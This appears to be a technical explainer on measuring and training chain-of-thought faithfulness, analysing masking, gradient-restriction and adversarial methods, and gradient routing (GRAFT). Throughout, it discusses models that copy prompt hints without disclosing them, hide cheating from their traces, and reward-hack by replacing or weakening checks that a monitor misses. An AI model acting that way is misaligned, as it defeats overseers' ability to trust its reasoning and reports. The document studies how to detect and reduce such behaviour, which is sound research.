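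The **filler-token** test began as a test of accuracy. Lanham and colleagues replaced the trace with dots to see whether the extra computing time alone would improve the answers. It did not, although Brauer and colleagues later found such a gain in DeepSeek V3. Other researchers turned the test into a measure of how often the answer changes. Wang and colleagues compute it over *M* questions as

$$\text{FT} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{\,\text{edited}} \neq \hat{y}_i\big]$$

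where *ŷ* is the original answer, *ŷ* with the label "edited" is the answer after the dots have replaced the trace, and the bracket counts 1 if the two differ. A higher value indicates more dependence on the trace.

The controlled direct and indirect effects come from Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They start with a question, such as whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and a trace explaining that the two gods represent different elements. GPT-4 then writes an altered question, about Neptune instead of Vulcan, and a trace to match, which explains that both are gods of the sea. With *Y* for the model's answer, the first subscript for the question and the second for the trace (0 for the original and 1 for the altered version), the effects are average losses of accuracy:

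$$\text{indirect effect} = \text{Avg}\big[\text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{01})\big]$$

$$\text{direct effect} = \text{Avg}\big[\text{Acc}(Y_{00}) - \text{Acc}(Y_{10})\big]$$

The indirect effect is measured by keeping the question about Vulcan and substituting the trace about Neptune, and the direct effect by keeping the trace about Vulcan and substituting the question about Neptune. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56 percentage points and a direct effect of 1, whereas GPT-4 had 21 and 30, so GPT-4 relied more on the question and less on the trace than ChatGPT did. Both models reasoned over their own traces. For models below 20 billion parameters, Paul and colleagues supply traces written by GPT-4 and call the effects "controlled", so those scores measure how a model uses GPT-4's reasoning rather than its own.

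Wang and colleagues keep the names **controlled indirect effect (CIE)** and **controlled direct effect (CDE)** but count changed answers instead of lost accuracy. The formula is the same as for filler tokens with a different edit. For CIE, they keep the question and substitute a trace that another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote. For CDE, they keep the evaluated model's own trace and substitute an altered question. A high CIE and a low CDE are better. Their results for two models before any faithfulness training show how far the four tests can diverge:

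| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Filler tokens | Early answering | CIE | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 92.2% | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.962 | 0.358 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LogiQA | 45.0% | 0.396 | 0.299 | 0.946 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Easy | 96.4% | 0.542 | 0.021 | 0.886 | 0.404 |
| Qwen3-8B, LogiQA | 52.0% | 0.370 | 0.303 | 0.960 | 0.202 |

On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Llama changed only 4 per cent of its answers when its trace was removed, but 96 per cent when it was given a trace supporting a different answer. It could answer most of these questions without reasoning, so a high CIE shows that a model will follow a trace, but doesn't show that it needed its own trace to answer.

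Qwen3-8B changed 54 per cent of its ARC-Easy answers when dots replaced the trace, but its early-answering score was close to zero. The first few sentences of the trace may have been enough to determine the answer. The dots may also have disrupted the model's processing, in which case the filler-token score overstates the model's dependence on the trace.

On LogiQA, where both models were right only about half the time, some of the changes may be due to chance. Wang and colleagues sample with some randomness, so an uncertain model can give two different answers to the same input. The formulas don't subtract these chance changes.

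Like Grad-DE, CDE also combines the effects of the direct path and the hidden-state route. When the model reads an altered question followed by the old trace, it computes new hidden states for the words of that trace, so a changed answer could have come through either route. A model might also change its answer for the sensible reason that the trace no longer fits the question.

### How reliable are these tests?

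Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built cases in which they knew the model's reason for an answer. They did this by altering facts in a model. For example, one version treated Berlin as the capital of France, and another treated London as the capital. Both versions should say Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons. An explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good test of faithfulness should give the faithful explanation the higher score.

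The study compared seven tests, including early answering and filler tokens, on two models and four kinds of task. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. Tests with a continuous score did better than tests with a yes-or-no result, perhaps partly because a yes-or-no test can give both explanations the same score, which counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues cite this study for the claim that filler tokens and early answering are among the most reliable tests. Even if they are, ranking high among tests that often fail is weak evidence that they are reliable. The study did not cover answer entropy or gradient shares, so it does not show whether those measures are reliable.

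Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object to testing faithfulness by editing the trace. A model that loses a step from its trace may reconstruct the missing information from its weights and give the same answer. The test then classes the trace as unfaithful even if it described the model's reasoning correctly. They instead train the model to forget the content of one step and ask the question again without a trace. If forgetting any step changes the answer, they call the trace faithful. They treat the share of faithful traces as a lower bound, because the model may have a second line of reasoning that leads to the same answer.

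In this test, the model answers without writing anything, so a model that always ignored its trace could still pass. The test can show that a trace describes knowledge the model uses, but not that the answer went through the trace, which is the question behind the training methods.

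## What does masking attention during the update do?

The update mask blocks the same attention as KL-DE does, but as part of training. When the network recomputes the probabilities of a sampled response, answer tokens can attend to the trace and to earlier answer tokens, but not to the prompt. Jia and colleagues do this by changing the attention scores before the softmax:

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow -\infty \quad \text{for all } i \in A,\ j \in P$$

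The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so every prompt token gets a weight of zero and the softmax divides the full weight among the remaining positions. Suppose an answer token has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for one prompt token, one trace token and one earlier answer token:

| Position | Ordinary score | Ordinary weight | Masked score | Masked weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 | 0.67 | −∞ | 0 |
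| Trace | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Earlier answer token | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.27 |

The trace token still has 2.7 times the weight of the earlier answer token. The mask has to apply in every layer, because answer tokens could attend directly to the hint in any unmasked layer.

Trace tokens attend to the prompt as usual, so with the same weights, their recomputed probabilities match those in vanilla RL. The mask changes only the answer's part of the loss.

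### What the loss now rewards

When a response has a positive advantage, the update makes its answer more likely given the information the answer tokens can get from the trace positions. In the earlier example, the update can therefore credit response 1's correct answer only to that information, and no longer to the professor's guess. For response 4, which reached 30 in its trace but answered 35, the update still pushes toward 35, but it can't do so by strengthening attention from the answer to the guess, because that connection no longer affects the loss.

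For the same reason, the mask also keeps penalties from reaching the direct path. Suppose a response copies a wrong guess while others in its group solve the problem. Its advantage is negative, so vanilla RL would tend to weaken the connection that carried the guess. Under the mask, the update can only lower the copied answer's probability given the trace, which was probably low already. A model that copies hints before training begins therefore gets little direct pressure to stop.

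The mask also doesn't directly reward the model for writing the hint down. The trace is fixed during the update, and its tokens have the same advantages as in vanilla RL. Any effect on what the model writes in the trace probably comes later. If the weights change so that answers follow the trace more closely, a response whose trace states the professor's guess will end in that guess more often. When the guess is right, the response earns a reward, and ordinary reinforcement makes such traces more common.

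The mask also blocks legitimate uses of the prompt. In code repair, for example, the answer has to use the function name and input format given in the prompt. If the trace doesn't repeat them, the masked network has to recover them from hidden states or guess.

Where the answer begins also matters. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so it predicts the first answer token from the last trace token or from the marker that closes the trace. If that position counts as part of the trace, it can still attend to the prompt, so the mask has no effect on the first answer token and therefore none on a one-token answer. Jia and colleagues do not specify how they treat this boundary.

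### The mismatch between sampling and updating

The model generates each response with full attention, but the update scores the answer without access to the prompt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch as a limitation of the update mask.

Masking attention during the update changes ρ, the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In vanilla RL, ρ is about 1 at the first update after sampling because the weights haven't changed. But if an answer token had a probability of 0.9 when the model sampled it and has 0.3 under the mask, its ρ is 0.33 before the weights change.

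Suppose the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2. With an advantage of +1, the objective is

$$\min(0.33,\ 0.8) = 0.33$$

The unclipped term is the smaller one, so the gradient passes and the update raises the token's probability. With an advantage of −1, the objective is

$$\min(-0.33,\ -0.8) = -0.8$$

This is a constant, so the token contributes no gradient. The mask lowered the token's probability, but clipping treats the token as if training had already penalised it enough. If the model copies a wrong hint, the answer token could therefore receive no penalty, although the tokens of the trace would still receive one.

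The opposite can happen when a hint conflicts with the trace. Suppose the trace reaches the right result, but a wrong hint lowers the probability of the right answer to 0.3, and the model still gives that answer. Masking the hint might raise the probability to 0.8, a ratio of 2.67. The advantage is positive, but the ratio is above the upper limit, so the update does not reinforce the answer token that followed the trace. If the trace's result had been wrong, the advantage would have been negative, and the update would have applied it with 2.67 times its usual weight.

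All this assumes that the old probabilities come from the network with full attention, and the paper does not make clear whether they do. The researchers trained with verl, an open-source library that computes the old probabilities in a separate pass after sampling. It runs the network with the same function in that pass and in the update, so a mask inside that function would affect both. However, verl puts the network in evaluation mode for the old probabilities and in training mode for the update, so the researchers could also have used this difference to apply the mask only in the update. The word "mismatch" fits either version, because the model samples with full attention in both.

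The two versions would train the model differently. The next table shows how strongly the first update pushes on the token's output score, which the network converts into a probability. For an unclipped token, this push is the advantage times the ratio times one minus the current probability.

| Method | Old probability | New probability | Ratio | Push with advantage +1 | Push with advantage −1 |
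|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RL | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.10 up | 0.10 down |
| Mask in the update only | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.23 up | none |
| Mask in both passes | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 up | 0.70 down |

When the mask is applied in both passes, penalties affect the update again, but the ratio no longer corrects for the response having been sampled from a different distribution. The update treats the answer as though the masked network had generated it, even if that network would rarely have done so.

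When the mask is applied only in the update, answers with no support at the trace positions have little effect, whether they are rewarded or penalized. If the probability of 35 after a trace ending in 30 falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the upward push is only about 0.01. That would help against response 4, since the update would hardly reinforce an answer that contradicts its trace. The mismatch therefore has some benefit, but the ratio that produces it also causes the uneven treatment of penalties.

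### What the mask leaves open

The hidden-state route stays open throughout training, so the update can raise the probability of 35 in response 4 by training some trace position to store the professor's guess and the answer token to read it from there. Gradients can flow through this route but not through the text route, because the sampled words are fixed.

The mask may thus encourage the model to hide information in the trace positions as well as to use the written reasoning. Whether training with the update mask strengthens the hidden-state route has to be tested experimentally, and KL-DE can't show this because it uses the same mask. A model trained under the mask has also practiced answering without the prompt, so its KL-DE could fall for that reason alone.

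The mask applies only during the update, so the direct path from the prompt to the answer is still available whenever the model writes a response. In the example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the gradient of the answer loss with respect to the prompt's score is zero during the update, so nothing pushes that score down.

The prompt can still lose influence indirectly. If the update raises the trace's score from 1 to 3 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the prompt's ordinary attention weight falls from 0.67 to 0.26, while the trace's becomes 0.71 and the earlier answer token's 0.04. But attention scores depend on weights that the network shares across positions, so training could also raise the prompt's score unintentionally. Keeping the mask on when the model answers would block the direct path from the prompt, but that is a different method with different drawbacks.

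### What the four methods cost

Jia and colleagues compare the update mask with three other methods. The gradient mask lets the answer attend to the prompt in the forward pass but blocks the gradient through that attention. The CoT-only gradient lets only trace positions contribute to the weight gradients. Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training (FACT) perturbs the prompt's internal representation during the update.

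They describe the extra cost of each method by how it grows with the size of the problem:

| Method | Compatible with FlashAttention | Extra computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update mask | No | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ |
| Gradient mask | No | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ | $O(s^2 n_h L)$ |
| CoT-only gradient | Yes | $O(s d^2 L)$ | $O(s d L)$ |
| FACT | Yes | $O((L-\ell) s d^2)$ | $O(p d)$ |

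The paper does not define these symbols, but by the usual conventions, *s* is the number of tokens in the prompt and response together, *n_h* is the number of attention heads (attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer), *L* is the number of layers and *d* is the length of a hidden-state vector. For FACT, *ℓ* is the layer where the perturbation enters and *p* is the number of prompt tokens. The expressions leave out constant factors, so they do not give actual running times.

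FlashAttention, a widely used program for computing attention on graphics processors, accounts for the main difference. A simple implementation stores a weight for every pair of tokens. FlashAttention works through the pairs in small blocks and never stores all the weights at once. The number of pairs it processes still grows with the square of the length, but its memory use grows only in proportion to the length. Jia and colleagues lose this memory saving with both masks because the standard version of FlashAttention does not support them.

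The loss matters most in their general mathematics task, DAPO-Math, where they train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They allow 1,024 tokens for the prompt and 10,000 for the response, or 11,024 in total. The model has 28 layers with 28 heads each. At two bytes per weight, storing all the attention weights for a single response of maximum length takes

$$11{,}024^2 \times 28 \times 28 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 190 \text{ GB}$$

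Jia and colleagues trained on four Nvidia H200 processors, each with 141 GB of memory. The arithmetic task limits the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens, for which the same network would need only about 1.6 GB. The longer limit is almost 11 times as high and requires about 116 times as much memory.

The other two methods need far less extra memory. Each hidden state in this model has 3,584 numbers, so by the same rough arithmetic the CoT-only gradient would need about 2.2 GB and FACT about 7 MB.

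Jia and colleagues call both masks infeasible on DAPO-Math because of their quadratic complexity, and they compare only vanilla RL with the CoT-only gradient there. But the 190 GB figure applies only if the program keeps the attention weights of every layer until the backward pass. Gradient checkpointing, a common technique, discards intermediate values and recomputes them one layer at a time. The attention weights of one layer take about 7 GB, plus temporary copies of similar size. That would probably fit in memory, but training would be slow, so "impractical" may be a fairer description than "infeasible".

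### Do newer attention kernels remove the obstacle?

According to PyTorch's *FlexAttention*, an attention variant that doesn't fit an optimized kernel (a program that runs on a graphics processor) runs slowly and often exhausts the processor's memory. Jia and colleagues faced this problem. FlexAttention lets researchers write the variant as a short function and generates an efficient kernel from it. For the update mask, the function would reject any pair in which the attending token is in the answer and the other token is in the prompt. The function can read the boundaries, which differ between responses, from a separate table.

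Speed is no longer a strong objection on the processors that Jia and colleagues used. Colfax Research helped to build a version of FlexAttention on top of FlashAttention-4 and reports that it reaches 95 per cent of FlashAttention-3's speed in the forward pass. This version supports the forward and backward passes on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and on the newer Blackwell. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* found that the older version trailed hand-optimized kernels by much more on Blackwell than on Hopper.

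The update mask may not need a custom kernel, because the blocked pairs form a rectangle. A program could call ordinary FlashAttention once for the prompt and trace, then again for the answer tokens with only the keys and values of the trace and answer. The two calls would give the same result as the mask without storing the full set of attention weights.

The remaining work is mostly software engineering. When verl removes padding to use FlashAttention, it passes the network the tokens and their positions but no attention mask. Researchers would have to change the network's attention code, supply the boundary between trace and answer for every response, and check that the old probabilities use the intended version of attention. Memory no longer seems a good reason to rule out the update mask for long responses, but Jia and colleagues report no run that shows how well it works at that length.

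The gradient mask is harder to implement because its backward pass has to ignore connections that its forward pass uses. PyTorch's FlexAttention has separate settings for the two passes, but these control performance and numerical behaviour, not which tokens can attend to each other. A custom mask applies to both passes, so the gradient mask would also require changing how the program computes gradients.

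## What does restricting only the gradient do?

Blocking attention during the update changes the probabilities that the network recomputes, which distorts the ratio of new to old probabilities. The gradient mask and the CoT-only gradient avoid this problem because their forward pass produces the same numbers as in vanilla RL. Every ratio is therefore about 1 at the first update after sampling, and clipping works as usual. Only the backward pass differs, in that it leaves out some of the ways in which changing the weights would improve the objective.

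### The gradient mask

Jia and colleagues set *G_ij* to 1 when *i* is an answer token and *j* is a prompt token, and to 0 for every other pair. They then replace each attention score *z_ij* with

$$\tilde{z}_{ij} = \text{sg}(G_{ij}\, z_{ij}) + (1 - G_{ij})\, z_{ij}$$

where sg is the stop-gradient. When an answer token attends to a prompt token, the second term is zero and the score enters the calculation as a constant. For every other pair, the first term is zero and the score keeps its gradient. The new score always equals the old one.

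One prompt asks for 84 ÷ 12 × 5 and mentions a professor's guess of 35. When the network recomputes the probability of the answer 35, the answer token attends to the guess as it would in vanilla RL, but a reward for this answer can't directly raise the attention score between the answer token and the guess.

Because the gradient mask leaves the guess visible, it does little to train the trace to support an answer that the prompt already makes likely. If the guess has already made 35 nearly certain, a reward barely raises that answer's probability. The update mask can strengthen the reward's effect by hiding the guess.

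### Scores, weights and values

The formula stops the gradient only at the scores, so the gradient still reaches the value vectors of prompt tokens. If the guess has an attention weight of 0.67, its value vector receives two thirds of the gradient at the attention output. The update can then change that vector to make 35 more likely, which increases the guess's influence without increasing its attention weight.

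However, Jia and colleagues' overview of the methods describes the gradient mask as setting the gradient to zero for both the attention weights and the values. This version would stop the update from training the guess's value vector through the direct path. The paper doesn't say which version produced the results, and the difference matters for a second possible weakness.

### A loophole in the softmax

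Attention weights sum to one, so the prompt's weight rises when the trace tokens' scores fall, even if the prompt's own score doesn't change. Training can still lower the trace tokens' scores because the formula doesn't block their gradients.

Let *b_j* be the rate at which the objective rises as the attention output takes in more of the value vector at position *j*. With *b̄* for the average of these rates, weighted by attention, the gradient of the objective *J* is

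$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_j} = \alpha_j\,(b_j - \bar{b})$$

The update thus raises the scores of positions that help more than average and lowers the others. Suppose an answer token again has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a prompt token, a trace token and an earlier answer token. Only the prompt token, which contains the guess, makes the rewarded answer more likely, so *b* is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and the average is 0.67. Adding each gradient to its score once gives these new weights:

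| Position | Old weight | Gradient in vanilla RL | New weight in vanilla RL | Gradient under the mask | New weight under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.67 | +0.22 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trace | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0.19 | −0.16 | 0.22 |
| Earlier answer token | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.09 |

The mask slows the shift towards the prompt but doesn't stop it. When a wrong guess gets a negative advantage, the trace's score rises and the prompt loses some weight, though less than in vanilla RL. When hints are right three times out of four, a model that copies them gets more rewards than penalties, so the net effect could still favour the prompt.

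The version that stops the gradient through both weights and values would close this loophole in the example. The prompt's contribution would be treated as a constant and the other two positions contribute nothing to the objective, so none of the three scores would receive a gradient.

Jia and colleagues do not discuss the loophole. It may help explain why the gradient mask, like vanilla RL, produced traces that almost never disclosed the cheating in their code-repair task. But the calculation is only suggestive. A real network computes each score from a query and a key using weights shared across positions, so training can't move three scores independently. The gradient mask also made traces mention the hint more often in the arithmetic task, which we would not expect from the loophole alone.

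A larger gap may lie in the layers that follow attention. Once an answer position has attended to the professor's guess, these layers process that information, and their parameters still receive gradients. The update can train them to turn a guess into an answer more reliably. Stopping the gradient through the attention scores, weights and values doesn't prevent this, because the guess is still present in the forward pass.

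### The CoT-only gradient

The CoT-only gradient restricts those weights directly. Most of a language model's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply the vector at each position by the same matrix. At each position *t*, the method of Jia and colleagues computes the layer's output as

$$\mathbf{y}_t = m_t\,\mathbf{x}_t \mathbf{W} + (1 - m_t)\,\mathbf{x}_t\,\text{sg}(\mathbf{W}) + \mathbf{b}$$

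Here **x**ₜ is the input at that position, **W** is the weight matrix, and **b** is a constant vector that some layers add. The mask *m*ₜ is 1 at trace positions and 0 elsewhere. Trace positions use the ordinary weights, while prompt and answer positions use a frozen copy with the same values. The output doesn't change, but using the weights at prompt and answer positions doesn't contribute to their update.

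A layer with a single weight shows the effect. The gradient for that weight is the sum, over positions, of the input times the gradient that arrives from the loss:

| Position | Input | Incoming gradient | Contribution in vanilla RL | Contribution under the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Trace | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Answer | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.5 | 0.2 |

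In vanilla RL, the prompt position dominates this update, even though the model isn't trained to predict the prompt. The prompt position's gradient comes from later tokens that attended to it. Under the CoT-only gradient, the trace position alone determines how the weight changes.

Jia and colleagues use AdamW, an optimizer that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. A uniform reduction in the gradients therefore largely cancels out, so the fall from 1.5 to 0.2 doesn't mean that training becomes seven times slower. The direction of the update matters more. If the contributions at the prompt and the trace had opposite signs, vanilla RL and the CoT-only gradient could move the weight in opposite directions.

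### How the answer's loss reaches the trace

The answer still affects training, although answer positions contribute nothing to the weight gradients. The stop-gradient applies to a layer's weights but not to its inputs, so the gradient of the loss can pass back through the frozen layer to whatever produced those inputs.

Suppose response 1 earned a reward for answering 35. The backward pass starts from the probability of 35 and runs down through the layers at the answer position, without changing the weights used there. In each attention operation, it reaches the keys and values that the answer token used. The network computed some of these at trace positions, with trainable weights. The update can therefore adjust those weights so that a trace position produces a key that gets more attention from the answer token, or a value that makes 35 more likely.

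The gradient that flows into the prompt has no effect on training. Prompt tokens can attend only to earlier prompt tokens, so this gradient never reaches a trace position and passes only through frozen linear layers. Training also can't directly adjust the answer token's query, because the weights that produced it were applied at an answer position. This means training can't directly teach an answer token to attend to the professor's guess, though it can still teach trace positions to supply information that the answer token already attends to.

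This favours solving the problem in the trace. In the earlier example, training reinforces the steps that led to 35 and the way those steps supported the answer, but it does not directly reinforce copying 35 from the prompt into the answer.

As with the update mask, the first answer token may be an exception. If the position that predicts it counts as part of the trace, that position attends to the prompt while the weights there remain trainable. A one-token answer could then receive full credit for copying the guess. The formula also leaves **b** unmasked, so every position can still change this vector in layers that have it.

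### What the CoT-only gradient leaves open

The weights are shared, so an update based on trace positions changes the computation at every position. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight in the example falls by 0.02, which lowers the outputs by 0.04 at the prompt, 0.02 at the trace and 0.06 at the answer. The biggest change is at the answer position, which contributed nothing to the update. Multiplying these changes by the incoming gradients gives a total fall in the loss of about 0.03, of which only 0.004 comes from the trace. With other numbers, the same update could lower the loss through the trace but raise it through other positions.

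A skill learned in the trace can therefore carry over to the direct path. If training makes the model better at finding a guess in the prompt and writing it into the trace, the same weights may make it better at copying the guess straight into the answer. Nothing in the update specifically counteracts this, and a penalty for copying a wrong guess can't directly change the weights through their use at the answer position.

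The softmax loophole remains in a narrower form under the CoT-only gradient, which doesn't mask attention scores. If the prompt helps more than the trace, the update can change the trace's keys to attract less attention. But in the code-repair task, the CoT-only gradient was the most consistent method at making the model disclose its cheating in the trace, so the loophole can't easily explain why the gradient mask did so much worse. The weights at answer positions are a better candidate explanation, because they can learn to use information from the prompt under the gradient mask but not under the CoT-only gradient. This is an inference from the formulas, and freezing those weights under the gradient mask could test it.

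Like the update mask, both methods leave the hidden-state route open. The CoT-only gradient trains this route directly, because the answer's loss can reach trace positions only through their hidden states. The model could therefore learn to store the professor's guess in those hidden states without writing it in the trace.

But the model also uses the hidden state at a trace position to predict the next word of the trace, which may explain why the method can still make traces more informative. If the update makes a position store the number 35, it may also make the model more likely to write "35" next. Brauer and colleagues saw a similar connection on systems of equations, where each intermediate value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. Neither they nor Jia and colleagues tested whether the CoT-only gradient works this way.

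### Gradient routing

Masking gradients to control what a network learns is an older idea. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, developed it as a way to choose which part of a network learns from which data. They treat the network as a graph in which each node computes a value and passes it to its children, and they give every connection a weight *a*. The gradient at a node *v* is then

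$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u \in \text{child}(v)} a_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

If every *a* is 1, this is ordinary backpropagation. If an *a* is 0, its connection still works in the forward pass but carries no gradient. The researchers can choose different values for different examples or tokens. Their sample code combines a masked value with a stop-gradient, as the gradient mask does.

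Jia and colleagues don't cite this work, but both their methods fit its definition. The gradient mask sets *a* to 0 on connections through which answer tokens attend to prompt tokens. If a weight counts as a node, the CoT-only gradient sets *a* to 0 between that weight and each of its uses outside the trace.

Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They sent the gradients for digits 0 to 4 to one half of the numbers and those for 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty that kept the numbers small. A separate network that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time. Restricting the gradients determined where the information went, even though the forward pass used all 32 numbers.

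Cloud and colleagues found that the effect can spread beyond the data they label, which they call absorption. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they restricted learning at positions that predict the word "California" to a single entry of the hidden state in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. A similar effect might help the methods of Jia and colleagues if it spread a habit of reasoning in the trace to other kinds of prompt, but it could equally spread a habit of copying.

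Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the mask applies. The 2024 method stopped gradients at activations, the values that pass between parts of the network. This also alters the gradients of every other weight that depends on those values, and some weights that the researchers want to protect can still change. Shilov and colleagues instead compute all gradients normally, then discard those of the protected weights. They tested both methods on removing Spanish from a bilingual model with 64 million parameters. The new method removed more Spanish and preserved English better at every rate of mislabelled data they tried.

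The two methods of Jia and colleagues differ in a similar way. The gradient mask blocks gradient flow between activations but still allows updates from the weights' use at answer positions. The CoT-only gradient lets the gradient flow between activations but discards the updates from the weights' use at certain positions. This parallel gives some reason to expect the CoT-only gradient to work better, but it is loose because Shilov and colleagues protect whole sets of weights, while Jia and colleagues mask positions that share the same weights.

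### Routing inside GRPO

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to GRPO. Its method, GRAFT, is meant to stop a model from cheating when an automatic monitor catches only some kinds of cheating. GRAFT adds two sets of neurons to a frozen model and uses the monitor to choose which sets each response trains, without affecting the reward. Responses that the monitor passes train both sets, while responses that it flags train only the "forget" set, which the researchers delete after training.

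Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B with an arithmetic puzzle in which the model returned both a solution and the program that checked it. The monitor detected cheating only when the model replaced the check with one that always passed. When they used the monitor to penalise flagged responses, the model stopped doing this but removed a constraint from the check in about 26 per cent of responses, which the monitor couldn't detect. With GRAFT, cheating of every kind was close to zero after they deleted the forget set. In a version of the task that didn't allow cheating, the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When they trained both sets on every response and then deleted one, the model cheated in roughly 22 per cent of responses, so much of the reduction in cheating came from the routing itself.

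Ward and colleagues are less certain why undetected cheating also disappeared. In this task, the model had already learned the detectable kind, so it had little to gain from trying other kinds. This can't explain their smaller experiments in which undetectable cheating continued throughout training, and their evidence for absorption in those experiments is weak. They also chose tasks in which a penalty was known to fail, and in some of these the model learned the intended task less well with GRAFT than with a penalty.

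Routing collected the cheating behaviour in the GRAFT model's forget set, but the model still replaced the check in up to 38 per cent of responses until the researchers deleted that set. Jia and colleagues have no corresponding step because they separate learning by token position, and the model uses the same weights at trace positions as when an answer token attends to the prompt. Deleting the shortcut would therefore also damage the reasoning. Their methods have to make the model rely on the trace while the direct path remains available.

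## What does perturbing the prompt adversarially do?

The two masks and the CoT-only gradient each remove a connection, a gradient or the contribution of certain positions from the update. Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training (FACT) keeps all of these. It shifts the network's internal representation of the prompt to increase the update loss, then trains the model on the shifted version. This is meant to teach the model to rely more on the trace, since it can't fully rely on the prompt during the update.

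### The steps of an update

Once the responses have their advantages, the training program does the following for each one:

1. It feeds the prompt, trace and answer through the network and computes the update loss, which is the GRPO objective with its sign reversed.
2. It runs a backward pass to find the gradient of this loss with respect to the prompt's hidden states at a chosen layer.
3. It moves every number in those hidden states by a fixed amount ε, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
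4. It recomputes the loss with the shifted states.
5. It updates the weights to reduce this new loss.

Jia and colleagues write the shift as

$$\delta^* = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{inner}}\big)\Big|_{\delta = 0}$$

where *δ* is a vector that the program adds to the prompt's hidden states and the inner loss is the update loss for the whole response, trace and answer together. The formula comes from the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, developed for images.

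The shift changes the prompt's internal representations but not its words. The trace and answer keep the same words and embeddings. But their tokens attend to the shifted prompt, so the network computes different hidden states for them and gives them different probabilities.

Jia and colleagues apply the shift at the embedding layer, before any attention. They set ε to 0.05 for the 1-billion-parameter arithmetic model and the 4-billion-parameter code model, and to 0.2 for the 12-billion-parameter code model. They don't explain the fourfold increase or say how large the embedding values usually are. A shift of 0.05 is slight if those values are around 1, but could erase them if they are around 0.05.

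### A penalty on sensitivity

For a small shift, the change in the loss is roughly each gradient times the corresponding shift, added up. Every shift has the same sign as its gradient, so every product is positive:

$$\mathcal{L}(h + \delta^*) \approx \mathcal{L}(h) + \sum_k g_k\,\delta^*_k = \mathcal{L}(h) + \varepsilon \sum_k |g_k|$$

Suppose the prompt's representation has only two numbers, with gradients of 0.4 and −0.2. If ε is 0.05, the perturbation raises the first number by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. The loss increases by 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.03. Training on the shifted prompt is therefore roughly the same as training on the original prompt with an added penalty for sensitivity to that prompt.

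Small shifts can add up because a prompt's representation contains many numbers. If 50 prompt tokens had 1,000 numbers each and the average absolute gradient were 0.0001, shifting every number by 0.05 in the direction that raises the loss would increase it by 50,000 × 0.05 × 0.0001 = 0.25.

The approximation treats the loss as linear over the length of the shift, which is doubtful. In tests on image classifiers, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the networks were much less linear in the direction of the gradient's sign than in a random direction. The formula describes the method's tendency better than the size of its effect.

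The penalty also resembles the numerator of Grad-DE, which sums the sensitivity of the answer loss to each prompt embedding. FACT's penalty includes the trace loss as well and measures the size of the sensitivity slightly differently, but training with it is close to training on the metric, so a drop in Grad-DE is weaker evidence for FACT than for the other methods.

### Responses with a negative advantage

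The shift raises the loss by making a sampled response less likely if its advantage is positive and more likely if its advantage is negative. The update then trains the model to give the good responses and avoid the bad ones despite the shift.

Making a bad response more likely can direct more of the blame for it to the prompt. Suppose the professor's guess and the trace both support the answer 35, and each adds an input of 1 times a positive weight to that answer's score. In vanilla RL, a reward raises both weights equally and a penalty lowers both equally. With ε at 0.05, FACT changes the guess's input to 0.95 before a reward and to 1.05 before a penalty, while the trace's input stays at 1. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so the guess gets 5 per cent less credit than the trace for a good answer and 5 per cent more blame for a bad one.

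FACT also changes the overall strength of the update. The following table assumes that the old probabilities come from the unshifted prompt, and gives the push on the token's output score, calculated as for the update mask. The shifted probabilities are invented:

| Old probability | Advantage | Probability after the shift | Ratio | Push in vanilla RL | Push under FACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
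| 0.9 | +1 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.10 up | 0.18 up |
| 0.9 | −1 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.10 down | 0.05 down |
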